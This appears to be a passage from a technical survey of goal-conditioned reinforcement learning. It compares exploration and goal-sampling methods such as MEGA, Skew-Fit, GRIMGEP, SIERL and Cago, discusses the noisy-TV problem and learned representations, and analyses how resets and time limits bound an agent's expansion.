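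- When MEGA was free to choose goals outside the buffer, it performed very poorly. Density is low everywhere the agent has never been, including places it cannot go.

Together, these results suggest that unseen goals are useful only if the agent can predict what will happen when it pursues them. The agent cannot tell a promising new position from an impossible one by counting past visits.

The world model's prediction may be wrong, especially far from familiar states. PEG may then choose a command because the model mistakenly predicts it will lead somewhere interesting, and a search through thousands of candidates is likely to find such mistakes. The immediate result is a poor starting point for the second half of the episode. The agent records what happened, and training on that record can correct the error, which is probably why the goals inside the wall disappeared. But if the agent falls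 over early, it learns nothing about the distant region that the model predicted wrongly, and the same mistake may recur.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that relying on simulated trajectories may be a particular weakness in long tasks. Their explorer helps because it seeks out transitions that the model predicts badly. With an explorer that used a different novelty reward, PEG still explored the ant maze, but less well.

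A world model can make poor predictions even between states the agent has already visited. *Learning World Models for Unconstrained Goal Navigation* (Duan, Mao and Zhu, 2024) gives the example of a model trained on a robot stacking blocks, which may predict unstacking poorly because the recorded trajectories run in only one direction. The policy then practices on transitions that could not happen in reality, and exploration suffers. The paper's method, MUN, sends the agent from one stored state to another, so that the buffer includes routes backward along old trajectories and between different ones. As goals, it picks states where the agent's actions differed most, such as those in which a gripper closes or opens. Duan and colleagues report that MUN learned more efficiently than versions of MEGA and PEG on six simulated tasks. MUN does not set goals outside the buffer, but its model is more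 reliable for transitions between the states inside it.

### Search-inspired frontiers in 2026

*Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Sotirchos, Ajanović and Kober, preprint, February 2026) adapts the idea of a frontier from search algorithms, which keep a list of places to expand next. Its method, SIERL, first sends the agent to a subgoal on the frontier and then towards the main goal of the task.

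SIERL's frontier consists of state-action pairs. When the agent enters a new state, SIERL adds a pair for every action available there, including those the agent has not tried. A subgoal can therefore combine a familiar state with an unfamiliar action, but the published algorithm counts the subgoal as reached once the agent enters the state, regardless of which action it takes next.

To decide which states are still on the frontier, SIERL measures the familiarity of the whole route,

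F = Π Nᵢ / (Nᵢ + 1),

where Nᵢ is the number of visits to the i-th state on the way. If a route has ten states and the agent has visited each 99 times, F is about 0.90. With nine visits each it is about 0.35. A distant state remains on the frontier until the agent has practiced the route to it, even if the state itself is no longer rare.

SIERL removes states whose familiarity is above a threshold and samples from the rest. It prefers states with low estimated costs from the start and to the main goal. It also prefers more frequently visited states, which is the reverse of MEGA's rule. Sotirchos and colleagues reason that the agent should master one subgoal before moving on, and that it may have reached extremely rare states by accident and be unable to reach them again.

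The SIERL experiments used small grid worlds, with ten runs per method. In three hallways that required a precise sequence of moves, SIERL reached the main goal about as reliably as an agent with novelty bonuses, and more reliably than ordinary Q-learning or hindsight relabeling. In a world of four connected rooms, it did about as well as hindsight relabeling and worse than novelty bonuses. The abstract's claim that SIERL outperforms dominant baselines at the main goal is therefore too broad.

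SIERL's advantage was clearer when the researchers tested the agents on random goals. Only SIERL and an agent trained on random goals could reach them, and SIERL did clearly better in the two larger environments. Yet when Sotirchos and colleagues removed the frontier filter, performance on random goals improved, apparently because the agent practiced a wider range of goals. The filter mainly helped the agent learn the main goal consistently. SIERL counts visits to each state, so in its present form it works only with discrete states and actions.

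## What the learned representation counts as new

An agent with a camera rarely receives exactly the same image twice, so it cannot use SIERL's method of counting visits to each state. Its encoder determines which images count as the same situation and which count as new. A coverage objective then spreads goals evenly over the encoder's codes, but the differences between codes may have little to do with what the agent could usefully learn.

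Suppose a robot arm can take four positions and a small screw on the table can lie in four places. That makes 16 states and a maximum entropy of 4 bits. An encoder that records only the arm has four codes, so the highest entropy the goal sampler can measure is 2 bits. The robot can reach this maximum by moving its arm without touching the screw. If the encoder instead records everything, including a television behind the table that shows one of 1,024 pictures at random, the maximum rises to 14 bits, but 10 of them come from pictures the robot cannot control.

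### How encoders lose small objects

A screw that covers 3 by 3 pixels takes up about 0.4% of a 48-by-48 image. A variational autoencoder that leaves the screw out reconstructs the image almost as well and avoids the Kullback–Leibler penalty for encoding the screw's position, so training may favor a code without it. Skew-Fit's density estimate includes a reconstruction term, so an image with the screw in an odd place may still get a slightly lower density. But the reward depends only on the codes, so if the code omits the screw, the reward would be the same wherever the screw ended up.

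Coarser image encodings lose more detail. Kovač, Laversanne-Finot and Oudeyer (2020), in *GRIMGEP*, tested a sampler that shrinks every image to 3 by 3 pixels, rounds each color channel to one of four levels and counts how often each result occurs. If the original image is 48 by 48, each pixel in the shrunken image is the average of 256 original pixels. Moving the screw can then change a pixel by at most 3.5% of the brightness range, while each level spans about 25%, so the sampler usually counts the images before and after the move as the same.

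Autoencoders can also encode irrelevant detail. *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that a variational autoencoder has to reconstruct the entire observation, including unimportant parts that vary a lot, such as the joint velocities of a simulated ant. In its experiments, this kind of encoder did poorly in every environment except a simple point-mass one. *ROLL* (2020) addresses both errors by cutting the object out of the image and encoding it separately, so that the reward depends on the object rather than the whole scene. This helps if the segmentation picks out the objects that matter. HOLMES can add latent dimensions for details that its older encoders miss, but the extra dimensions could just as easily encode noise.

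### Noise as an endless supply of new states

Researchers call the second error the noisy-TV problem. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, write the next observation as

o′ = g(s′, a) + ε,

where g is the part that follows from the new state and the action, and ε is noise. More data can teach an agent g, but no amount of data makes ε predictable. The television may be on from the start, or the agent may have a button that turns it on without letting it choose the picture.

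To see how this affects a coverage objective, suppose nine ordinary states each make up 10% of an agent's observations. The remaining 10% show a television with 1,000 equally common pictures, each of which counts as a separate state. If the density estimates are accurate, Skew-Fit's weights give the following goals.

| Skewing exponent | Goals that show the television |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| −0.25 | 38% |
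| −0.5 | 78% |
| −0.75 | 95% |
| −1 | 99% |

At −1, the goals are uniform over the 1,009 states, as the objective requires, but the agent spends almost all its practice trying to bring up particular pictures, which it can do only by luck.

### Three rooms and a television

Kovač and colleagues built a simulated environment, Explore3D, to test for this failure. It has three rooms containing 14 objects, which the agent sees in first-person images. Seven continuous actions let the agent move, turn the camera and switch a television on or off. Each episode starts in the television room, with the agent facing a clock and the television off. When the agent switches it on, the television shows a random photograph from a set of 50,000, and the photograph has a 10% chance of changing at each later step.

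The researchers ran Skew-Fit and the count-based sampler, which both drew goals from stored images. They tested with 20 goal images that together showed every object except the television. They scored each attempt from 0 to 1 by how well the objects visible in the agent's final view matched those in the goal image. The score ignores the distance and angle from which the agent sees an object.

Both samplers set so many television goals that the agents learned less about the rest of the environment. The agents' performance later declined because they lost skills they had learned.

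GRIMGEP adds a filter in front of the sampler. It first passes all stored images through a network that other researchers had trained to detect objects in photographs, compresses the results and sorts them into clusters. For each cluster it keeps a history of how well the agent has done at the cluster's goals, h₁, …, h_l, and computes the absolute learning progress,

ALP = |mean of the first half of h − mean of the second half|.

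GRIMGEP picks a cluster c out of C with probability

p(c) = 0.8 · ALP_c^T / Σ ALP^T + 0.2 / C,

where T controls how strongly it prefers clusters with high progress. The original sampler then chooses a novel goal from within that cluster. The table shows a made-up case with T = 1.

| Cluster | Recent rewards | ALP | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television pictures, never mastered | −5, −5, −5, −5 | 0 | 5% |
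| Clock, already mastered | −1, −1, −1, −1 | 0 | 5% |
| Office chair, improving | −6, −5, −4, −3 | 2 | 45% |
| Gallery picture, being forgotten | −1, −2, −3, −4 | 2 | 45% |

Because the measure is absolute, the agent practices a skill that is getting worse as much as one that is getting better, which helps prevent it from losing old skills. GRIMGEP also applies the filter to the autoencoder's training images and to the substitute goals used for relabeling.

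The next table gives the results after 1,000 epochs, averaged over 15 runs. The television column counts all goals sampled up to that point.

| Sampler | Television goals | With GRIMGEP | Test score | With GRIMGEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count-based | 80% | 10% | 0.147 | 0.477 |
| Skew-Fit, α = −0.25 | 45% | 10% | 0.332 | 0.516 |
| Skew-Fit, α = −0.75 | 23% | 15% | 0.369 | 0.537 |

All three improvements in score are statistically significant, but learning progress was probably not the main reason television goals became rarer. When Kovač and colleagues made GRIMGEP choose clusters at random with the count-based sampler, the agent still didn't set too many television goals. Clustering images already limits these goals, because thousands of different photographs fall into a few clusters instead of counting as thousands of separate states. Without learning progress, though, the agent kept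 setting goals near the clock and explored less of the other two rooms.

An earlier experiment in a two-dimensional world suggests that the filter also needs a sampler that seeks novelty. Only one of the world's three rooms had an object the agent could move. One agent sampled stored images uniformly. GRIMGEP directed it to that room, but it still did worse there than agents that combined GRIMGEP with Skew-Fit or count-based sampling.

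The filter depends on an object detector that learned from labeled photographs which kinds of things belong together, and Kovač and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the method to realistic scenes. A cluster can also show no progress because the agent hasn't yet found a way to begin learning it, a problem shared by DISCERN's controllability-based reward. Because of the fixed 20% in the formula, the agent still samples goals from such clusters.

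Learning progress can also serve directly as a reward. Hou and colleagues still call robust exploration with noisy televisions "an open problem". They train a network to predict observations and reward the agent for the fall in the logarithm of the network's error. If the error for a corridor falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the reward is ln 2, or about 0.69. For pure static, the error stays the same, so the reward is zero on average. They report that their agent explored more of a 3D maze than agents with other bonuses.

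### Why stronger skewing was less stable

Kovač and colleagues found that Skew-Fit's best score during training was higher at α = −0.25 than at −0.75. Photographs on the television look very rare at first, and a more negative α gives such images much larger weights, so they can quickly make up most of the practice goals. They also fill the autoencoder's training batches, which changes the codes that the reward depends on.

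According to the paper's appendix, the agent with −0.75 eventually stopped setting too many television goals, but the early excess had already harmed its performance. By 1,000 epochs, however, that agent had set fewer television goals in total and scored slightly higher, though the difference in score was small compared with the variation between runs. The evidence therefore suggests that training was less stable at −0.75, but not that the final result was worse. With GRIMGEP, the stronger exponent did slightly better on average, probably because most of the remaining rare images showed things the agent could learn to reach.

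### Close in the latent space, far away on foot

An encoder can record every relevant object and still give a misleading measure of distance. Suppose the agent stands one meter from the middle of a thin wall ten meters long, and the goal is one meter from the wall on the other side. The straight-line distance is 2 meters, but the shortest route around the end of the wall is about 10.2 meters. If the reward is the negative straight-line distance, it falls from −2 to about −5.1 as the agent follows this route to the end of the wall, so the agent may learn to stay where it is.

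A latent space learned from images can have the same problem. In an overhead view of a maze, moving the small dot that marks the agent from one side of a wall to the other changes few pixels, so the autoencoder may place the two images close together. Its training doesn't account for how many steps the agent needs to get from one position to the other.

Contrastive reinforcement learning bases its representation on time instead of appearance. Its value network, the critic, learns to distinguish a state that came later in the same trajectory from states in other trajectories. Two states tend to have similar codes if the agent often gets from one to the other, so the codes can account for walls between states.

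### Exact distances, random codes

If latent distance is misleading, more accurate distances should improve control. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues tested this in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (September 2026), using simulated mazes where they could compute shortest paths exactly. They described each goal by its distances from a set of landmarks (256 in the mazes with walking robots). Each agent learned offline, from a fixed set of recorded trajectories, with one of two algorithms.

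Six of nine comparisons between exact distances and a learned approximation showed no statistically clear difference. Exact distances did better in two of the others and worse in one. The researchers then added increasing amounts of noise to the exact distances in one large maze. At the highest noise level in one series, the codes ranked distant goals in roughly reverse order, yet no setting changed success by more than 7.6 percentage points. The confidence intervals are wide enough to allow for modest effects.

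Adding the same kind of information to the agent's description of its current position had a much larger effect. The table shows the success rates of one algorithm, GCIVL, in the large maze with a four-legged robot.

| Goal description | Position features | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Raw coordinates | No | 15.7% |
| Exact distances | No | 30.0% |
| Random numbers, fixed for each location | No | 31.9% |
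| Learned distances | No | 32.2% |
| Raw coordinates | Yes | 71.0% |
| Learned distances | Yes | 83.9% |

The position features are 256 sines and cosines of the robot's coordinates, which give neighboring positions clearly different inputs. Even random numbers worked well for marking the robot's current location, and success was about 40 points higher than when random numbers marked the goal. The policy's success apparently depended more on distinguishing places than on measuring the distance between them. Sakib and colleagues do not know exactly why this helps, and the benefit did not extend to manipulation tasks or to mazes where the agent is a simple point.

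The study is only indirectly relevant to learned goal spaces. Its agents never explored or chose practice goals, and they observed coordinates instead of images. In RIG and Skew-Fit, the encoder that produces the goals also encodes the current state for the policy, so a better encoder could help even if the goal codes themselves did not.

### Directions instead of coordinates

Work from October 2026 reached a partly different result with agents that collected their own data. Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, changed how a contrastive agent receives its goal. Raw coordinates may point straight through a wall. Their method, DCP, instead subtracts the current position's code from the goal's code,

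v = ψ(goal) − ψ(current position),

and gives the policy the direction and length of v. During training, DCP aims for waypoints. Every 25 steps it draws 32 states from a pool of 512 recently visited ones and picks the one whose code best matches the final goal.

DCP had a higher average success rate than standard contrastive learning on seven of nine simulated tasks, with five runs per method. In the easiest of three tasks where an arm pushes a cylinder, success rose from 4.4% to 55.4%. In a task where a four-legged robot had to move a ball, success fell from 22.6% to 12.9%. A version without waypoints did even better than DCP on all three cylinder tasks, so the gain there came from the direction input. But 7 of that version's 45 runs never reached the goal, while every DCP run reached it at least once.

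In a U-shaped maze, DCP's latent distances had a rank correlation of 0.76 with true path lengths, compared with 0.47 for standard contrastive learning, yet both agents succeeded about 85% of the time during training. This is consistent with Sakib and colleagues' claim that more accurate distances alone do not improve control. DCP's large gains on other tasks do not necessarily contradict that claim, because v changes with every step and so also gives the policy information about its current state.

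Swaminathan and colleagues also replaced the pool of visited states with a model that generates waypoints, which the agent may never have visited. In a maze with a narrow gateway, this raised average success from 27% to 52%. When they moved each generated waypoint to the nearest stored state, success fell to 20%, because that state could lie on the wrong side of the gateway.

### Exploration with a single goal and no sampler

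A learned representation can also drive exploration without a goal sampler. In *A Single Goal is All You Need* (2024), a contrastive agent pursues the same goal in every episode, such as a green block in the left-hand bin, and receives no rewards, demonstrations or subgoals. The robot arm learned simpler skills, such as moving its hand and pushing the block, before it ever put the block in the bin. The researchers said they had no clear theory of why this worked.

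In October 2025, Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, proposed an explanation. The encoder gives each state s a vector ψ(s) of length 1. If the critic represents each action by the average vector of the states that follow it, the policy in effect maximizes the discounted sum of

ψ(s) · ψ(g),

the similarity between each state it visits and the goal g. The agent is therefore drawn to states that look like the goal according to its current representation.

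At first all the vectors are nearly the same, so every state looks like the goal. Training the critic to tell visited states apart shrinks the component their vectors share, because that component doesn't help distinguish them and leaves less of each unit vector to express differences. If the shared component has length 0.9, for example, the rest has length √(1 − 0.81), or only about 0.44. As the shared component shrinks, visited states become less similar to the goal while unvisited states stay similar, so the agent goes to unvisited states next. Once the agent finds the goal, similarity rises along the successful route and the agent keeps using it. Bastankhah and colleagues prove that similarity falls to zero under simplified conditions, including a fixed goal vector and symmetric starting values, but they show the later rise only in experiments.

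The effect also appeared without a neural network, when the researchers stored a vector of 16 numbers for each state in a lookup table. But when they stored a separate similarity value for every pair of states, the agent needed about 100 times as many samples to find the goal. The vectors help because changing them to distinguish two states also affects each state's similarity to the goal.

An agent given an imaginary goal that matched no state in the maze covered the whole maze and then wandered at random. An agent that drew a new random goal vector in each episode often got stuck in small areas. This comparison isn't evidence against Skew-Fit or MEGA, because they choose goals from experience rather than at random.

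The researchers also compared the single-goal agent with one that received a novelty bonus. They ran both for 300,000 steps in a four-room maze, once unmodified and twice with an extra coordinate. In one modified version, the coordinate changed at random in one room, like a noisy television. In the other, the agent could control the coordinate, but it was irrelevant to the goal. The table shows how much of the grid each agent covered.

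| Maze | Grid cells | Novelty bonus | Single goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra coordinate | 121 | 82% | 90% |
| Random coordinate in one room | 371 | 91% | 36% |
| Irrelevant coordinate under the agent's control | 1,331 | 65% | 40% |

The novelty agent had better coverage in both extended mazes, but it also spent two to four times as long in the noisy room as the single-goal agent. The noise reduced the success rate by about 8% for the single-goal agent and 11% for the novelty agent, so the difference in success was much smaller than the difference in coverage.

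The single-goal agent covered most of the ordinary maze without novelty rewards or diverse goals, so broad exploration does not always need a coverage objective. The agent still tends to move away from states it has already visited, because of how its representation changes. A coverage objective may still be useful when the user's goals are unknown. The single-goal agent explores less once it reliably reaches its target, and it neglected most of the irrelevant coordinate, which might have mattered to a different user. Bastankhah and colleagues extended the method to two goals at once, but they specified both in advance.

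### Keeping the agent out of a room

Because the agent avoids states that look unlike its goal, Bastankhah and colleagues could steer it by editing the representation. They set the vector of every state in one of the four rooms to −ψ(g), the opposite of the goal's vector. The agent avoided that room during and after training, and found other routes to the goal. This worked for two different rooms.

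The same technique can also attract the agent. When the researchers gave a small patch of the maze the same vector as the goal, the agent often detoured through it, even in episodes where it reached the real goal. An encoder that mistakenly represented a dangerous place as similar to the goal could presumably draw the agent there too. The researchers call these safety experiments preliminary. Someone must identify the unsafe states beforehand, and the intervention makes the room unattractive without physically blocking it, so the agent could still enter.

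## Whether the pressure to expand has an end

An agent that chooses goals at the frontier can move well beyond its early experience. It is a stronger claim that a coverage objective pushes the agent outward without end. The argument for indefinite expansion has three premises:

1. Every new state raises the highest entropy the agent can attain.
2. Training selects for higher entropy.
3. There are always more states to reach.

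New states raise the attainable entropy, but each adds less than the one before. Training selects for entropy through the goal sampler, usually not through the policy's reward. Whether new states ever run out depends on the environment, especially on which changes a reset undoes.

### Shrinking gains from new states

If an agent spreads its visits evenly over N cells, the entropy is ln N nats. One more cell adds ln((N + 1)/N), which is roughly 1/N.

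| Cells visited evenly | Entropy (nats) | Gain from one more cell | Gain from doubling the cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.61 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 0.0001 | 0.69 |

The entropy gain never reaches zero and ln N has no upper limit, so diminishing returns do not end the expansion by themselves. They could end it if the training process weighed each gain against drawbacks such as wear on a robot. Skew-Fit and MEGA only compare goals with one another, so they favor a rare goal even when it adds almost nothing to the entropy.

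A new cell raises the maximum entropy the agent can attain, but the actual entropy also depends on how the agent divides its time among cells. If an agent that visited 100 cells equally often found another and spent half its time there, the entropy would fall from 4.61 to 3.00.

Measured entropy can also rise when the agent reaches no new states. Pitis and colleagues point out that differential entropy, the version for continuous quantities, changes when the same goal space is described in different coordinates. Doubling the scale of one coordinate adds 0.69 nats, as much as doubling the size of the region the agent covers. They did not have this problem with their hand-chosen coordinates, but an agent that keeps retraining its encoder might. Rising entropy in a learned latent space is therefore weak evidence that the agent is reaching more states.

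### The sampler's objective and the policy's reward

Pitis and colleagues divide a goal-setting agent into separate procedures, including one that selects goals and one that computes rewards. MEGA favors rare states when it selects goals, but its reward is the ordinary one for reaching a goal. Skew-Fit makes the same division.

The policy becomes versatile because the sampler gives it varied goals, but it gets no reward for variety itself. If the goal is to keep a door closed, the policy earns the most reward by keeping it closed, however often it has done so before, and would lose reward by trying a new angle. The pressure to expand therefore ends once a user sets the goals instead of the sampler. OMEGA shifts to the user's goals during training, and the entropy of its achieved goals then declined.

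Neither sampler plans a long expansion, so neither would choose a common state now because it might open up many new states later.

Some other methods reward the policy itself for novelty, as LEXA does with its explorer. The pressure to expand then acts on the policy directly, but this does not guarantee a growing set of skills. Pong and colleagues object that policies trained on novelty rewards visit new states and then quickly forget them as other states become more novel.

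### How resets and time limits bound the reachable set

Skew-Fit's analysis assumes a state space of finite volume, where expansion stops once the goals are uniform over all valid states. An unbounded space has no maximum-entropy goal distribution, because spreading goals evenly over 2N cells always gives more entropy than spreading them evenly over N cells.

A time limit can create a bound even in an infinite space if every episode begins at the same place. On an open grid where the agent moves one cell or stays put at each step, the number of cells it can reach in n steps is

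1 + 4(1 + 2 + … + n) = 2n² + 2n + 1.

In 50 steps, the agent can reach at most 5,101 cells, so the entropy cannot exceed 8.54 nats. In 500 steps, it can reach at most 501,001 cells, which raises the maximum entropy to 13.12 nats. Pitis and colleagues used 50-step episodes for three of their tasks and 500-step episodes for the four-legged robot.

Expansion can have a finite limit that no real experiment would reach. In the bit-flipping task from the hindsight experiments, an agent can reach any of about 10¹⁵ strings within 50 steps. If it found a billion new strings a day, it would need about 3,000 years to see them all.

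*Layered State Discovery for Incremental Autonomous Exploration* (Chen, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a more general case, building on a 2012 framework by Lim and Auer. The environment may have infinitely many states, but the agent has a finite set of actions, one of which always returns it to the start, s₀. A state is L-controllable if some policy reaches it from s₀ in at most L steps on average. This is stricter than the usual definition of a reachable state, which requires only a non-zero probability of eventually reaching the state (*Improved Sample Complexity for Incremental Autonomous Exploration in MDPs*, 2020).

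Chen and colleagues express expansion as an operation on a set of states X:

T(X) = {s : V_X(s) ≤ L}.

V_X(s) is the lowest average number of steps from s₀ to s for a policy that resets whenever it leaves X. The operation therefore collects every state that the agent can reach within L steps by moving only through X. On the open grid with L = 50, the set grows from the starting cell to 5 cells, then 13, then 25. After the fiftieth application, the set has 5,101 cells, and the fifty-first adds none.

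The states in the set when this process stops are called incrementally L-controllable. Lim and Auer proved that there are finitely many of them, even in an infinite state space. The set can leave out states that are quick to reach. For example, an agent's first action might take it to one of 100 side rooms at random, all leading to the same hall. The hall is always two steps away, but reaching one particular side room takes about 200 steps on average, counting resets. With L = 50, no side room qualifies, so the hall, which can be reached only through them, does not qualify either. Lim and Auer added this restriction because finding every L-controllable state can require exploring the whole state space.

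Random noise also adds little to this set, even if it is endlessly novel. Suppose each press of a button shows a random television picture. The agent can produce a particular picture within 50 steps on average only if at least one press in 50 shows it. At most 50 pictures can be that common, however many the television can show.

Raising L allows more expansion but takes increasingly more steps. Chen and colleagues give an algorithm with a guaranteed limit on the number of steps it needs. For a given accuracy and set of actions, this limit grows roughly in proportion to L times the number of controllable states. On the open grid, doubling L from 50 to 100 roughly quadruples the number of controllable cells, so the limit rises about eightfold.

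### Lasting changes and missing resets

These bounds depend on the reset undoing what the agent has done. Suppose a room has 20 switches and the agent has time to flip only one per episode. If every reset turns all the switches off, the agent can reach 21 settings. If the switches stay as the agent left them, it can eventually reach 2²⁰ settings, or about a million, and the maximum entropy rises from 3.04 to 13.86 nats.

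Removing resets altogether has a similar effect on distance. If each episode starts where the last one ended, ten 50-step episodes can take the agent as far as one 500-step episode, so the time limit no longer restricts how far the agent can eventually go.

The environment may still limit expansion. Pong and colleagues' physical door-opening robot worked without resets, but its hand was confined to a 10 cm cube and the door opened no further than 45 degrees. Expansion can continue without end only if progress lasts and the environment has an unlimited supply of distinct states.

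Resets can also help exploration by freeing an agent that is stuck. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) compared simulated tasks that never reset with versions that had a 1-in-1,000 chance of resetting at each step. Averaged over ten runs, the agents generally learned significantly better policies with resets. In a task where a humanoid had to stand up, the agent without resets appeared to stay trapped in a small region for a long time. In a swimming task, resets helped largely because they confined exploration to a smaller part of the state space.

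*Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) describes a similar failure in a simulated arm that had to reach a target. Without a reset every 50 steps, the arm visited a narrower range of positions and often stayed still or got stuck at the limits of its base joint for long periods. Further tests suggested that the algorithm explored adequately only while its value estimates kept changing.

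In these studies, an agent's actual coverage could shrink even when removing resets allowed it to go further. The agents were pursuing assigned tasks, however, so the results don't show how Skew-Fit or MEGA would behave without resets.

### What happens in longer runs

In bounded environments, expansion ends. Pitis and colleagues found that the entropy of MEGA's achieved goals rose quickly to a maximum in the point maze and the ant maze, and that the agent began to succeed at the user's goals at about the same time. In the four-room world, Skew-Fit's goals ended up almost evenly spread. Pong and colleagues measured their entropy on a 121-cell grid, so it could not exceed ln 121, or about 4.80 nats.

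*Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026) reports that a method called ROVER fully covered multi-room and maze environments, with both position data and images, and did so substantially faster than the alternatives. ROVER trains a policy to cover the space, and the policy was still doing so at the end of training. An agent can therefore run out of new states and still keep moving through the ones it has already visited.

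In the block-stacking task, the designers did not confine goals to the table, and MEGA pursued goals off its edge. Pitis and colleagues remark that an unconstrained agent like this may start to set unsafe goals. The entropy objective gives a block on the floor the same value as an equally rare block on top of another. The 50-step episodes limited how far the blocks could go, so the experiment shows expansion into unwanted states but not endless expansion.

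The Lenia experiments come closer to continued growth. HOLMES found a new type of pattern during an additional 10,000 trials, and Lenia has far too many possible patterns for any search to exhaust. But neither these extra trials nor the longer robot experiments can show that discoveries would continue indefinitely.

### Counting the outcomes an agent can choose

An agent may visit many states without being able to choose among them. Empowerment measures the range of outcomes that it can bring about on demand. Pitis and colleagues define it as the channel capacity between goals and outcomes. In information theory, a channel carries a message from a sender to a receiver, and its capacity is the most information it can carry per use. Here the goal G is the message and the achieved outcome A is what arrives:

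E(s₀) = max I(G; A).

The maximum is over all possible goal distributions, for episodes that begin in s₀.

Suppose a robot can reliably leave a door closed or wide open, but when its goal is "ajar" or "half open", it leaves the door in one of these two middle positions at random. If all four goals are equally common, the mutual information is 1.5 bits. It is highest, at log₂ 3 or about 1.58 bits, when a third of the goals are "closed", a third are "wide open" and the remaining third are divided between the two middle positions. This maximum is the robot's empowerment. If the robot learns to choose between the middle positions, its empowerment rises to 2 bits, even though it was already visiting all four positions.

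Pitis and colleagues argue that MEGA pursues something close to empowerment. Selecting rare goals raises the entropy of what the agent has achieved, and training with relabeled goals reduces the uncertainty about what it will achieve when given a goal. Together, these roughly maximize

H(all achieved goals so far) − H(outcome | goal).

This is an approximation for two reasons. MEGA optimizes over the goals the agent practices, which need not follow the goal distribution in the definition of empowerment. The first entropy also covers the agent's whole history instead of what its current policy can do.

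MEGA has the agent practice goals at the frontier rather than goals drawn from the distribution it is meant to master. Pitis and colleagues left open whether separating practice goals from target goals would help other algorithms that maximize empowerment.

Historical entropy can overstate the agent's abilities because it includes past achievements that the agent may not be able to repeat. Knocking a block off the table once by accident, for example, increases coverage without necessarily increasing empowerment. Empowerment is also limited by the number of outcomes the agent can reach. With 5,101 possible outcomes, it cannot exceed log₂ 5,101, or about 12.3 bits, even if the agent has perfect control.

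### Keeping practice close to demonstrations

Designers can also limit the goals deliberately. *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (Duan, Qiu and colleagues, January 2026) introduced Cago, which takes its practice goals from recordings of an expert completing the task.

For every state in a recording, Cago counts how often the agent has come close to it. The last state with enough visits, for example 100, marks how far the agent can get. If that state is at step j of a recording with n steps, Cago draws a goal at random from the steps k that satisfy

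|k − j| ≤ δn,

where δ sets the width of the window. With a 200-step recording, j = 80 and δ = 0.1, the goals come from steps 60 to 100. The window moves forward as the agent improves and stops at the end of the recording.

After the agent reaches its goal or runs out of time to do so, a second policy takes over for the rest of the episode. This policy imitates the expert with some randomness, so the agent explores beyond the goal but usually stays near the demonstrations. Cago trains a world model on the resulting data and uses trajectories simulated in that model to improve the goal-conditioned policy.

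Duan and colleagues tested Cago on 11 simulated manipulation tasks, with only 10 or 20 demonstrations for most. They ran each method eight times and tested it on 100 starting situations unseen in training. On five difficult robot-arm tasks, Cago learned faster than the alternatives and reached higher final success rates. On three tasks with a robotic hand, the competing method MoDem learned faster at first, but Cago overtook it. On the remaining three tasks, only Cago reached high success rates.

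These results depended partly on how the agent chose its goals. In tests on three tasks, performance fell significantly when the agent always aimed for the end of the recording or moved its goals forward on a fixed schedule. The imitation policy also helped, because it explored more usefully than random actions did.

The main experiments compare Cago with other methods that use demonstrations and with a standard world-model agent, so they don't show whether it would outperform Skew-Fit or MEGA if they had the same recordings. Cago confines its goals to make learning more efficient, but nothing physically keeps the agent near the demonstrations. Cago also needs to start each training episode in the initial state of a recording, which Duan and colleagues identify as a key limitation.

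### Moving along the frontier without crossing it

A different approach lets an agent explore the frontier but discourages it from going further. *Escaping Offline Pessimism* (Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues, March 2026) proposes this for robots that learn in a simulator and then operate in the real world. The policy stays fixed during deployment, so the robot collects data without changing its behavior in unexpected ways. Researchers can later use the data to improve the simulator or train a new policy.

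The method requires a function U(s) that estimates how unreliable the simulator is in state s. The researchers choose a moderate level of uncertainty, U_mid, at which the robot should explore. Simply rewarding the robot for being at that level fails, because it can stop at one point on the boundary and keep collecting the reward. Roknilamouki and colleagues call this "parking". They instead reward each movement Δ by

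r′ = α(s) · (∇U · Δ) + β(s) · (W∇U · Δ),

where ∇U points in the direction in which uncertainty rises fastest. In two dimensions, the matrix W turns that direction by 90 degrees, so that it points along the boundary. The weights are

α(s) = tanh(U_mid − U(s)) and β(s) = 1 − |α(s)|.

Suppose U_mid is 0.5. Where the uncertainty is 0.2, α is about 0.29, so the robot earns reward for moving towards greater uncertainty. At 0.8, α is about −0.29, and the same movement reduces the reward. At 0.5, α is zero and β is 1, so only movement along the boundary affects the reward. Without the second term, the robot would gain nothing by circling the boundary, because it would end at the same uncertainty where it started.

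The researchers tested the reward in five runs of a two-dimensional navigation task. The agent circled the uncertain region and rarely made unsafe moves. A second agent, rewarded only for being near the chosen level, stayed in a small part of the boundary. When the researchers added a reward for reaching a destination, the first agent circled the boundary, then headed for the destination near the end of the episode.

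The boundary is an incentive and can give way to other incentives. A theorem in the paper limits how much time the best policy spends at uncertainty levels more than ε away from U_mid. Ignoring a small error from the size of the steps, that share is at most

(R + v_max − v₀) / (v_max · tanh ε).

R is the extra task reward the agent gets by leaving the boundary, v_max is an upper limit on the reward for moving along the boundary, and v₀ is the minimum reward for that movement under a policy that always stays on the boundary. If R is zero and v₀ is 90% of v_max, the agent spends at most 22% of its time more than 0.5 away from the chosen level. For a distance of 0.1, the formula gives a limit of about 100%, so it guarantees nothing. A large task reward weakens the guarantee further.

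The experiment also used a hand-written uncertainty function. A real robot would need to estimate it, and Roknilamouki and colleagues require an estimate that never understates the simulator's error. With more than two dimensions, the agent can move in many directions along the boundary, and no single choice of W is correct. The agent might then keep circling one narrow loop and leave most of the frontier unexplored.
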